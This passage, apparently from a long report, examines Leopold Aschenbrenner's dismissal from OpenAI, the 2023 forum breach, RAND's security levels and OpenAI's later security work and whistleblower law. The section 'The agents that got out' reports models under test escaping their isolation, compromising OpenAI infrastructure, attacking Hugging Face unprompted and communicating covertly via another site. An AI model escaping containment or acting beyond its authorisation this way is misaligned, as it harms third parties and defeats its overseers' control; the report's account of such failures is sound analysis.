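The alleged "racist" remark is also a little easier to understand in context. Federal and California law prevent OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, the Times reported, and by some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. An HR department could reasonably worry about how a memo on Chinese espionage would affect colleagues from China. But Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and that this "comes with some risks". If Aschenbrenner's paraphrase of the HR employee is fair,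 Knight's acknowledgment of those risks suggests he didn't share the employee's view that worrying about them is racist.

### What colleagues remember

Goldman spoke to more than a dozen people who knew Aschenbrenner or his business, including former colleagues. Some remembered him as abrasive, politically clumsy and sometimes arrogant, which may help explain the HR warning.

The people Goldman quotes on Aschenbrenner's manner don't claim to know why OpenAI dismissed him. They were also looking back from 2025, when he ran a $1.5 billion fund and some in AI safety thought he had sold out. Managers who found him abrasive also promoted him, by his account, and Sutskever responded to the promotion with something along the lines of "Leopold's amazing. We're lucky to have him."

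The holiday party story is potentially more damaging. Aschenbrenner allegedly told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs, or AI chips, OpenAI had. A rival who knows that number has a good idea of what a company can build. According to one researcher, Aschenbrenner said it "just straight out in the open".

Both men deny the exchange. Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false" and said he often discusses AI trends using public information. A bystander could have mistaken an estimate based on such information for an internal figure, though people who worked at OpenAI might well have known the difference.

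Goldman reports that the alleged remark was unrelated to the firing, so it is relevant at most to whether Aschenbrenner was careless with secrets in general. The charges he says OpenAI put to him don't include the remark, even though investigators had talked to his colleagues and searched his messages. Perhaps nobody told the investigators about it, or they didn't believe it. Aschenbrenner could also have left it out of his account.

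### Claim by claim

The table compares Aschenbrenner's main claims with OpenAI's public answers. "Never answered" means no OpenAI spokesperson has publicly confirmed or denied the claim.

| Claim | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI in public |
|---|---|---|
| He raised security concerns with the board | Asserted | Accepted |
| OpenAI's security was badly inadequate | Asserted | Denied; it disagrees with his "characterizations" |
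| Leadership was unhappy that he gave directors the memo | Asserted | Never answered |
| HR formally warned him for doing so | Asserted | Never answered |
| An HR employee called worry about Chinese espionage "racist" | Asserted | Never answered |
| A lawyer asked about his loyalty and the board crisis | Asserted | Never answered |
| He leaked confidential information | Denied; he says he shared one harmless document | Official reason, according to Goldman; no details given |
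| He was unforthcoming about who received the document | Denied; he says he forgot | Known only from his account |
| He discussed policy with outsiders | Accepted; he says this was normal | Known only from his account |
| OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for the firing | Asserted | Never answered |
| The memo was in fact a major reason | Asserted, on the strength of what he says OpenAI told him | Denied; his concerns "did not lead to his separation" |
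| OpenAI abandoned its promise of computing power | Asserted | Denied by Kwon |

OpenAI has denied Aschenbrenner's conclusion about why it fired him but has not disputed the particular events he based it on. The last two rows about the memo also contain separate claims, because someone at the company could have told him that the memo mattered and been wrong about why the people in charge fired him.

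### Whether both accounts can be true

Even if the HR warning tipped the decision towards dismissal, OpenAI could still maintain its public position that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" if it regards the warning as discipline for how he raised them. On that view, he was free to believe that security was poor and to tell his superiors so, and his only mistake was going over their heads.

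Bourgeois's sentence allows for this, because the word "this" in it could refer to the concerns themselves or to the act of raising them. The June statement is harder to read so narrowly, because OpenAI specifically included the concerns he had raised with the board. A careful lawyer might still separate what he told the directors from his decision to approach them, but most readers would take the statement to mean that going to the board had done him no harm.

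The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a reason for the dismissal. An OpenAI manager could see the leak as the reason and the earlier warning as background, as a court might treat a previous conviction at sentencing. Aschenbrenner, who thought the leak charge was absurd, would naturally give the warning more weight.

One of his statements is much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. He told Patel that the company had said it wouldn't have fired him if not for the memo. If somebody with authority over the decision said that and meant it, the memo did lead to his separation in the ordinary sense, even if it did so through a warning, and OpenAI's account would be misleading at best. OpenAI is plainly right only if he misheard or exaggerated, or if the person who told him misunderstood the decision.

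The spokespeople may not have known which it was. Press officers usually work from what managers and lawyers tell them, and nothing suggests that Bourgeois was present when OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. Her denial is good evidence of the company's preferred position, but much weaker evidence of what anyone said to him in April.

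## The reported breach and the incident nobody has identified

In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023, and it connected the break-in to Aschenbrenner's memo. That breach may not be the incident that prompted him to go to the board, though the report seemed to confirm his account. OpenAI says it had dealt with the breach before he joined, and he says the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo.

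### What the hacker took

Two people familiar with the breach described it anonymously to the Times, in the article the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted. The hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, and copied details about their design. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

The hacker took algorithmic secrets, or at least pieces of them, and apparently no model weights. Aschenbrenner thought people underrated this kind of loss. How much it mattered depends on what was in the posts. Researchers discussing a new model might reveal the idea that makes it work, or only that it is going well, and nobody outside the company knows which they revealed.

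Executives told the staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the breach a threat to national security, and the company didn't inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

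OpenAI has confirmed the outline. A spokesperson said in an email that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. That sounds like one particular flaw, but the company hasn't described it. It is also unclear how the hacker got in, how long the hacker could read internal chats, and how OpenAI knew that this was a private individual, as heise's *Attackers were able to read internal chats at OpenAI* pointed out. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) concluded that "we must assume" the breach was no worse than the company had told its employees. That assumption isn't necessary, though there is no competing account.

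After hearing the news, some employees feared that China could steal from OpenAI too, and they questioned how seriously the company was treating security. If one person acting alone could read the forum, an intelligence service presumably could as well.

### Dates that don't fit

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board "after the breach". If OpenAI is right about when he joined, anything he wrote there would have come after the breach, whatever prompted it. But readers naturally took "after" to mean "because of". A day later Fortune (2024) wrote that "that breach led" him to send the memo, and SecurityWeek also treated the breach as the trigger.

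The Times made one firm connection, writing that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach" on a recent podcast, presumably Patel's. Bourgeois assumed this in OpenAI's July reply, which referred to "this incident, which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined".

The version of the article in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, lacks both that sentence and the earlier clause saying that executives had informed the board. An editor cutting for length would be unlikely to single out the two passages that say the board knew. More likely, the Times added both after the first version went out, perhaps at OpenAI's request. Anyone who read only the shorter version had no reason to notice a problem with the dates.

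A month before the Times article, Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wrote the memo first, that the major security incident happened "a few weeks later", and that he went to the board only after that. Transformer and thezvi both reported this order in June 2024, when the forum breach was still secret.

Aschenbrenner's other remarks support OpenAI's account of when he started. The date of his vesting cliff suggests that he started no earlier than April 2023, and Patel says the superalignment team "had just started" when Aschenbrenner joined. Altman was still proposing such a team in meetings that spring, according to a New Yorker article quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*.

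Aschenbrenner might have joined just in time for the all-hands meeting, since Bourgeois said only that the company had told the board before he joined. But the breach was over by the time he became an employee, so he can't have written an internal memo a few weeks before it.

### The link in the transcript

The words "major security incident" in Patel's transcript used to carry a link. A footnote now says that the linked item "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to", but doesn't identify the item or the incident he meant.

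The interview came out a month before the Times article, so either someone added the link later or it pointed to another event that was already public. If it pointed to the Times article, the footnote almost proves that Aschenbrenner was not talking about the forum breach, because only someone who knew what he meant could have made the correction, presumably after hearing from him. If the link pointed to another event, the footnote rules out only that event.

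Patel could have linked to the Times article after 4 July 2024 if it described the right incident, so the lack of a new link is weak evidence that it describes a different one. But the footnote is undated and may be older than the article, and people don't often update the links in an old transcript.

### One incident or two

The simplest explanation is that there were two incidents and the Times confused them. Its reporters had learned of a breach at OpenAI in 2023, and a former employee had mentioned on a podcast a major security incident there that year without saying what it was. The reporters could easily have assumed the two were the same. OpenAI's press office, asked about the forum breach, would then have answered about that breach.

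If this is what happened, both OpenAI and Aschenbrenner are right about the dates, and OpenAI had a second serious security problem in 2023 that it has never disclosed. It could have been another hack, an employee taking files without permission, or a mistake that exposed sensitive documents to people who shouldn't have seen them. Aschenbrenner called the incident "major", but he was more easily alarmed about security than most of his colleagues.

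No later report seems to have identified an incident that serious, but this isn't strong evidence that it didn't happen. The forum breach stayed out of the press for more than a year, even though executives had announced it to the whole staff. An incident that only a few people knew about could stay secret for much longer.

A later story, from the New Yorker article quoted by Zvi, describes a different incident, in which nothing was stolen. An employee pulled aside Tasha McCauley, then a director, to ask whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman hadn't mentioned it in many hours of briefing the board.

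Alternatively, Aschenbrenner, who was speaking up to a year after the events, may have misremembered their order. Perhaps he joined, heard about the forum breach, wrote the memo because of it and took it to the board, then later misremembered when the breach happened. Most of his account would still be right, since OpenAI accepts that he raised security concerns with the board, but his stated reason for going over his managers' heads would be wrong. He says he went to the directors because of something that happened after leadership had read his warning. That event is the turning point of his story, and people are less likely to misplace a turning point than a detail.

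A milder possibility is that Aschenbrenner only heard about the forum breach some weeks after writing the memo, and told Patel loosely that it "occurred" then. A newcomer who had missed the all-hands meeting could have found out late, and this would fit with what the Times and OpenAI both say. But he had shown the memo to several colleagues and a couple of members of the leadership. It's hard to believe that none of them mentioned the recent breach after reading a memo about how easily someone could steal OpenAI's secrets.

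Two incidents seem more likely than one. Reporters could have mixed them up by making a reasonable guess about an unnamed event, while the other explanations require Aschenbrenner to have been wrong about his own reasons or his colleagues to have been oddly silent. The best reason for doubt is that the Times may have known more than it printed. It reported that Aschenbrenner thought his dismissal was politically motivated, which is not how he had put it to Patel, so its reporters may have spoken to him. If they did, they could have asked him which incident he meant.

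Which incident it was affects how leadership probably saw the memo. If it was the forum breach, the directors already knew about it and the company considered the problem fixed. Executives would have been annoyed with a new employee for raising it again, and they could have told the board that it was under control. A new incident a few weeks after the memo would have been much more embarrassing, because security would have failed after leaders had read a warning that it was inadequate. Once the directors had the memo, they could see that some leaders had been warned, which would help explain why the board "hassled" those leaders and why the leaders were so unhappy with Aschenbrenner.

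Knowing when the later incident happened would also make the memo much easier to date, and might show whether Aschenbrenner went to the board before or after it removed Altman in November 2023. OpenAI could resolve part of this by saying whether it had any other major security incident that year. Bourgeois didn't say that the forum breach was the only one, though possibly nobody asked her.

### Why OpenAI didn't call the FBI

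Executives decided how to handle the forum breach before Aschenbrenner joined, or at the latest around the time he did, so the decision can't have been a response to his memo. It is still some evidence of how they thought about theft by states shortly before he began warning them about it.

OpenAI appears to have treated the hacker's identity as the main question. It decided that the hacker was a private individual and that the breach was therefore not a national security matter, so it saw no need to call the FBI. But companies are not very good at working out who has broken into their systems. The FBI can demand records from internet providers and compare a break-in with what it knows about foreign groups. By not calling, OpenAI gave up the best available check on its conclusion about the hacker.

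A private individual can also sell what he takes. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Jackson that "state-backed cybercrime groups and mercenaries" were aggressively targeting AI companies. He was speaking generally, and nothing suggests that this hacker passed the material on to anyone. But OpenAI's finding of "no known ties to a foreign government" concerned the hacker, and is only weak evidence of where the stolen details ended up.

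In OpenAI's defence, it wasn't obvious in 2023 that the theft was dangerous. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the Times a year later that her company's latest technology would probably not be "hugely harmful to a lot of society" in someone else's hands. She said it might speed something up for a bad actor later, but called this "really speculative". Amodei was talking about misuse, whereas Aschenbrenner worried more about a rival government catching up. How much the theft could have helped such a government depends on what the hacker read.

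Companies also have ordinary reasons not to call the police. Investigators want access to internal systems, and news of a breach is more likely to get out once there is an investigation. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell the public, because American breach disclosure laws mostly cover personal data. Executives who took Chinese espionage seriously could have made the same decision about a hacker they believed was acting alone. The decision suggests they were too confident in their own investigation, but it doesn't establish that they were indifferent to theft by a foreign state.

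Executives also told the board and the entire staff about the breach in April 2023. Any employee could have gone to a reporter, which suggests the executives weren't trying to bury it. Telling the board seems slightly at odds with Aschenbrenner's claim that leadership was furious when directors heard about security from him, but executives may be happy to brief a board themselves and still resent an employee who does it without asking. They chose what directors heard about the breach, but had no control over what Aschenbrenner told them in his memo.

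## How well OpenAI was protected against state theft, 2023 to 2026

Aschenbrenner wrote in his memo that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors. Whether he was right affects how to judge the leaders who read it. They may have been dealing with an alarmist, but if he was right, then by his account the company formally warned an employee for telling directors something true and important. Checking the claim won't reveal why OpenAI fired him, because he could have been right about security and still have lost his job for leaking.

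The early-2023 breach is only a small part of the evidence, because what an apparently lone hacker took shows little about what an intelligence service could have done.

### RAND's five levels

In May 2024, the month after the firing, the American research organisation RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts, including government security staff and senior security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These include ordinary hacking, bribing an employee, planting a spy among job applicants, and using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

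The researchers then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and professionals attacking at random | Multifactor login, basic limits on access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
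| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access to weights, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state services in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

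Protecting model weights from state theft requires RAND's security level SL4 or SL5, depending on how badly a government wants them. RAND estimates that leading intelligence services can run the operations SL4 is meant to stop more than 100 times a year. They reserve their most capable operations, which SL5 is meant to stop, for a handful of targets. Aschenbrenner thinks AI will be decisive for national power. If he's right, OpenAI would be one of those targets and would need SL5.

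But RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. No AI company in 2023 could have kept out a determined top intelligence service, so in one sense the memo was bound to be right, and a manager could fairly have asked what OpenAI was supposed to do about it. The memo's real accusation is in the word "egregiously", which implies that OpenAI fell far short of what it could have done.

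RAND's experts disagreed about how much a company should do. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state. They argued most about measures that slow research. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unfeasible. If OpenAI's leaders resisted measures like these in 2023, they could have found respectable experts who agreed with them.

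RAND supports Aschenbrenner on timing. Some of the work for SL5 could take years, and RAND wrote that if AI improves quickly, companies need to start investing at once, and much more than they seemed likely to. Aschenbrenner had made a very similar argument, that a company can't wait until its weights are valuable to protect them, when RAND had published at most an interim version of its study.

RAND's summary of the security levels is also relevant to an HR employee's alleged remark that worry about Chinese espionage was "racist". The summary includes insider-threat programmes at SL3 and occasional integrity tests for employees at SL4, without singling out any nationality. If Aschenbrenner's memo called for checks like these on everybody with access, he was asking for something security experts consider normal.

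RAND's 2024 security levels cover only model weights. RAND left out algorithmic secrets partly because they are harder to protect. It first adapted the levels to such secrets in July 2026, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. When Aschenbrenner wrote his memo, there was no comparable scale for how well a company protected its algorithmic secrets.

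### Where AI companies stood

The main chapters of the 2024 study don't rate any company, and nobody seems to have published a rating of OpenAI on RAND's scale. The nearest thing is Lisa Thiergart's estimate for the industry in her May 2025 talk, *Security*. She co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years.

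She estimated that most leading companies were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3", that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops. RAND rules that out at SL2, so any company where this was true hadn't finished that level.

Thiergart's estimate is an informed guess. She talks to these companies, but her project depends on the problem being serious, and she said that none of them state their level publicly. If most of them were only approaching SL3 in the spring of 2025, though, OpenAI was probably no further along when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo in 2023. It would then have been at least one level short of stopping even the standard operations of leading state services.

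It would also have left OpenAI in much the same position as its rivals. A former member of Anthropic's security team argued in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the industry in general was unprepared for motivated top state actors, but thought the problem "quite solvable". OpenAI's leaders could have told Aschenbrenner that he was holding them to a standard no competitor met. He would presumably have answered that matching competitors' security would not protect OpenAI from Chinese intelligence.

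### What insiders said

The best evidence about OpenAI in particular is *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), submitted to a Senate subcommittee by a former engineer at the company. Saunders wrote that OpenAI had not prioritized internal security, and that during his three years there, there were "long periods" when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, "including GPT-4".

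On RAND's scale this is a failure at SL3, the level that should stop a disloyal employee. It also matters for state theft. If any one of several hundred engineers can take the weights, a foreign intelligence service can recruit or blackmail one of them, or hack an engineer's laptop and impersonate its owner, without having to defeat the company's outer defences.

Saunders didn't say exactly when the vulnerabilities existed or how long OpenAI took to fix them. He couldn't have stolen GPT-4 before it existed, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, so the problem may have overlapped with the memo or ended shortly before it. He also didn't explain how an engineer would have got GPT-4's weights out unnoticed, and RAND cites an estimate that they take up terabytes.

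He isn't a fully independent witness. He writes about the superalignment team as "we", so he may well have known Aschenbrenner and his memo, and he was asking the senators for legal protection for whistleblowers. But he was describing something he could have done himself, not just repeating a colleague's opinion. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, and many people at OpenAI would have known if he was making it up.

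Jan Leike was less specific. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*. In another post, which the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman reproduced, he listed security first among the subjects he thought deserved much more of the company's effort. He was worried that OpenAI wasn't on course to get these things right.

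Leike gave no example of a weakness, and the order of a list in a social media post shouldn't be given much weight. But he does support Aschenbrenner's complaint about priorities. He was a senior employee who had seen how the company divided its time and money, and he also thought security got too little of both. OpenAI could take some comfort from the appearance of "confidentiality" further down the same list, because it meant that even the head of Aschenbrenner's team thought the company should guard its secrets better, a month after it had fired one of the team's researchers for leaking.

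Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, gave a more favourable picture. In July 2024 he told The New York Times that the company had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT and was working to stay ahead of the risks. He was speaking for his employer in an article about a breach, but there is no reason to think this was untrue. His account of OpenAI's investment also doesn't contradict Saunders's account of the results, because a fast-growing company can spend more on security every year while the number of engineers with too much access grows even faster.

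Nobody has publicly reported that a state stole OpenAI's weights, but a theft could have gone undetected or undisclosed. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state operations they knew of had never become public, and hackers working for states usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

The memo's central claim was very probably correct. If Saunders is right, OpenAI for long periods couldn't reliably have stopped one of its own engineers, let alone a foreign intelligence service. The word "egregiously" is harder to defend, since other companies may have been just as exposed. But a company doesn't need a government's help to control what hundreds of its employees can reach, and companies outside AI had been dealing with that problem for decades.

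### What OpenAI did after the firing

On 3 May 2024, about three weeks after firing Aschenbrenner, OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, a post on protecting model weights. The company wrote that "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" were pursuing AI and that it defended against them every day. The post names no country, but the phrase is a euphemism for foreign intelligence services. Whatever the HR employee thought of the subject in 2023, the company was now willing to discuss it in public.

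The post proposes six security measures. The most technical would change the chips that run AI. Each chip would have its own cryptographic identity, and the weights would stay encrypted until they reached an approved chip, so anyone who copied them from a server couldn't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this approach, called confidential computing, was a strategic next step, and RAND includes it in SL4. OpenAI said the approach still needed research and investment, so in May 2024 the company evidently lacked one of the main defences against states. OpenAI wasn't to blame for this, because RAND also considered the technology unready for production.

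OpenAI had sufficient reasons to write this post without the memo. The company itself mentions voluntary security commitments it had given the White House, and early versions of suitable chips were only then coming onto the market. The memo could still have prompted the post, since OpenAI had had it since the previous year. The post also ends by inviting security experts to apply for grants and jobs.

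A month later, OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* described controls the company already had. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, several people had to approve access to unreleased weights, and the company restricted what traffic could leave its network. A system called AccessManager gave researchers only the permissions they needed, for a limited time.

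OpenAI is unlikely to have built all the security controls it described in June 2024 in the two months after Aschenbrenner left, so it was probably doing serious security work while he was telling people that leadership cared about security only in words. But he also says that the board "hassled" leadership after reading his memo, and some of the controls could have resulted from that. Knowing when OpenAI introduced them would help show whether the memo played a part. Saunders's testimony is consistent with either possibility, because he was describing an earlier period than the company was.

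The board set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May, two weeks after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike's posts had embarrassed the company, so public criticism of its safety record explains the committee better than the memo does. Paul Nakasone joined the board in June, as thezvi noted in *AI #69*. Nakasone is a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying service, and few people know more about how states break into networks. He was also useful to a company that wanted the American government to trust it and buy from it.

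A memo like Aschenbrenner's would have been better received after these two steps, though neither shows that he had persuaded anyone. Under the company's later rules, the committee can demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

### DeepSeek and the clampdown of 2025

The biggest reported change in how OpenAI's staff worked came to light in July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had restricted which employees could learn about sensitive algorithms and new products. Staff on a secret project could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers that weren't connected to the internet, used fingerprint checks at some doors, and blocked unapproved outside connections.

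According to the newspaper, OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up the work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training a new model on the answers of an existing one.

DeepSeek explains why OpenAI hurried, but it doesn't explain the measures very well. A company can distil a rival's model by sending large numbers of questions to the public product, and fingerprint scanners do nothing to stop that. The new rules instead protect algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner says he warned about in 2023. Perhaps DeepSeek's success made executives take Chinese competitors seriously, and they then did what their security staff had wanted for some time.

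OpenAI also had commercial reasons to limit which researchers knew about a project. Meta, Google and other American companies were competing for the same researchers, and a researcher who has never heard of a project can't take it to a new employer. Such rules would be worth having even without the threat of spying by China or any other country.

Distillation has remained a concern. OpenAI's list of posts, *Security*, includes one from 30 September 2026 on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. RAND counts distillation among the ways to steal a model, but it is a different problem from the one in the memo because it produces an imitation of the model without giving the attacker the weights.

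### Written commitments

OpenAI also set out its security commitments in writing, mainly in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. The first version appeared in December 2023, and the second, published in April 2025, was still in force in September 2026. The company promises security controls for any model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. These include strict limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, constant monitoring and independent audits.

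Most of these controls also appear in RAND's lists for SL1 to SL3. But OpenAI didn't specify a RAND level or say which attackers the controls should stop beyond "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to the Chinese Ministry of State Security. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise, because a company can have every control on the list and still be an easy target for a state.

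OpenAI promised additional safeguards during the development of models that reach the higher "Critical" level, but did not specify them. A critique published at the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out the gap. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had done so. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 version of the framework still applied, although OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it would revise it.

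Astra is a more tempting target for theft than GPT-4 was. A government that stole its weights could use it to hack around the clock, without OpenAI's limits on its use. This supports Aschenbrenner's narrower claim that weights would soon be worth much more to an intelligence service, but it doesn't prove his forecast about AGI.

OpenAI says it wrote another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to comply with Californian and European rules. The Californian law requires large AI developers to describe how they protect their models from theft, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. The framework describes encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and monitoring for unusual behaviour by insiders. It doesn't mention states as attackers either. It promises to protect assets including weights, training data and customer data, but doesn't mention research methods.

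The Californian law also requires companies to report some security failures to regulators, generally within 15 days if unauthorised access to a model leads to injury or damage. If the law had existed in early 2023, OpenAI probably still wouldn't have had to report the forum breach, because the hacker didn't reach a model.

Selling AI to governments gives OpenAI another reason to invest in security. In its policy for data centres in other countries, OpenAI promises monitoring and audits to keep access tightly controlled. Foreign governments would want that assurance before hosting a centre, as would American officials who might have to approve one. Any answer OpenAI gave to Aschenbrenner's question about building AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments would also have to include strong controls.

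The memo might have contributed to any of these steps, but nobody can trace any of them to it. Without its text, nobody can compare Aschenbrenner's recommendations with what OpenAI did. Other pressures fit the dates better. Readers could credit him for the company's eventual move in the direction he had wanted, or see it as what every large technology company does once it has something worth stealing.

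### The agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI's security failed in a way that Aschenbrenner, as far as anyone knows, hadn't predicted in his memo. The company was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned down. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, though nobody had told them to attack it.

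The failure was at least partly one of network security. The models had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet (Fortune, 2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had written in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it ran models in isolation "with restricted egress by default", meaning they normally can't send anything out. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, called the episode a "failure of safeguards and containment" in a letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026), and cited researchers who had found agents using another website to communicate with each other for weeks.

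These incidents test how well OpenAI controls access inside its own network, not how well it can defend against a state. The agents started on the company's computers, with tools the company had given them, while a foreign hacker has to get in first. Foreign hackers also have options the agents lacked, such as bribing a technician or waiting quietly for a year.

The incidents are still relevant to state theft, because a state's hackers who get in will face the same internal barriers. At SL3, RAND tells companies to have two independent layers of defence, on the assumption that the attacker is already an insider or knows of a flaw that nobody else does. The agents fitted this description quite well, and OpenAI's layers failed in at least part of the research network. The servers with the most valuable weights may have been better protected than a test environment.

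OpenAI's repairs also suggest what had been missing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and was reducing "standing privileges" (permissions that a user or program holds all the time). It had also changed its network so that breaking into one part wouldn't by itself open up the rest. In June 2024 it had described a system that gave researchers only temporary permissions, so either it had never applied that idea everywhere or the research network had outgrown it.

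To make the repairs, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it was watching, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. By Aschenbrenner's account, leadership wouldn't accept even small trade-offs for security in 2023, when his internal memo warned of a theft that might happen one day. It accepted very large ones three years later, after a failure that had damaged another company and that OpenAI couldn't keep private.

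Leaders could also cite the 2026 response in their defence, but the defence is flawed because they raised the barriers only after the agents had got past them. The models of 2023 couldn't have done anything like this, and halting training for weeks to protect GPT-4 would have been odd. Leaders who thought in 2023 that they should match security to the danger of each new model could say that they did so.

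### The position in late 2026

Since July 2026, OpenAI and its critics have been more concerned with what its models might do than with who might steal them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's newest overview of its safeguards, published on 18 November, has headings on containing models during research, watching them inside the company and preventing misuse by customers, but none on theft. The two problems overlap, since barriers that contain a model can also stop thieves, and Thiergart had argued in 2025 that companies should treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. But isolating a model does little to stop an employee from memorising a research method.

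Outside experts still don't have enough information to say how OpenAI's security compares with RAND's levels. OpenAI says it has passed audits against common standards such as ISO 27001, which large businesses normally require of their software suppliers. These audits show that a company has sensible controls and follows them, but they don't include an attempt to steal the model weights by a team as skilled and patient as a foreign intelligence service.

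SL5 was still some years away for everyone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, called for a national programme to reach it and argued that the government and AI companies would have to work together on hardware, buildings and staff. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft of detailed requirements, aims for companies to reach that level in 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing because those take years to plan. If AGI arrives around 2027, as Aschenbrenner predicted, even companies that follow the standard will reach SL5 a year or two after it.

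## How employment law would treat the memo

Most Americans work "at will", which means either side can end the job at any time without a good reason. OpenAI didn't need to show that Aschenbrenner had leaked anything. It could have fired him for being annoying about security, for refusing to sign the letter in November 2023, or for no reason at all. The law forbids only certain reasons for firing an at-will employee, such as race or, in some cases, reporting wrongdoing.

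In California, where OpenAI is based, Aschenbrenner would have to show that the law protected him when he took the memo to the board and that doing so contributed to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, he has good evidence that it contributed. It is much less clear that the law protected him.

### Proving why OpenAI fired him

A contributing factor only has to play some part in a dismissal, so it is much easier to prove than a but-for cause, without which the dismissal wouldn't have happened. One federal court counts anything that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision" as a contributing factor.

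California uses the easier test. Its main whistleblower law is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. In 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, legislators added section 1102.6, which sets out who has to prove what. The employee must show that whistleblowing was more likely than not a contributing factor. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons".

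Some courts kept using an older test that required employees to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court ended this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (Kruger, 2022). Wallen Lawson stocked a paint maker's products in shops. He complained that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade, so that the shops would have to sell it off cheaply and the company wouldn't have to buy it back. The company eventually stopped the practice, but the supervisor continued to evaluate Lawson and some months later recommended firing him for poor performance.

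A federal judge threw out Lawson's claim because he couldn't show that the stated reason for firing him, his performance, was a pretext. Kruger wrote that he didn't have to show this. An employer can have a genuine reason for firing someone and still be liable if it also had a retaliatory one. So Aschenbrenner wouldn't need to prove that the leak charge was a pretext, and OpenAI could lose even if it sincerely objected to the brainstorming document.

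If someone at OpenAI did tell Aschenbrenner that he was being fired rather than warned because of the earlier warning over the memo, and if the law protected his going to the board, he could probably win even under a but-for test. The statement would make the memo a contributing factor in his firing. It would also badly damage the company's defence, because it implies that the leak alone deserved only a warning.

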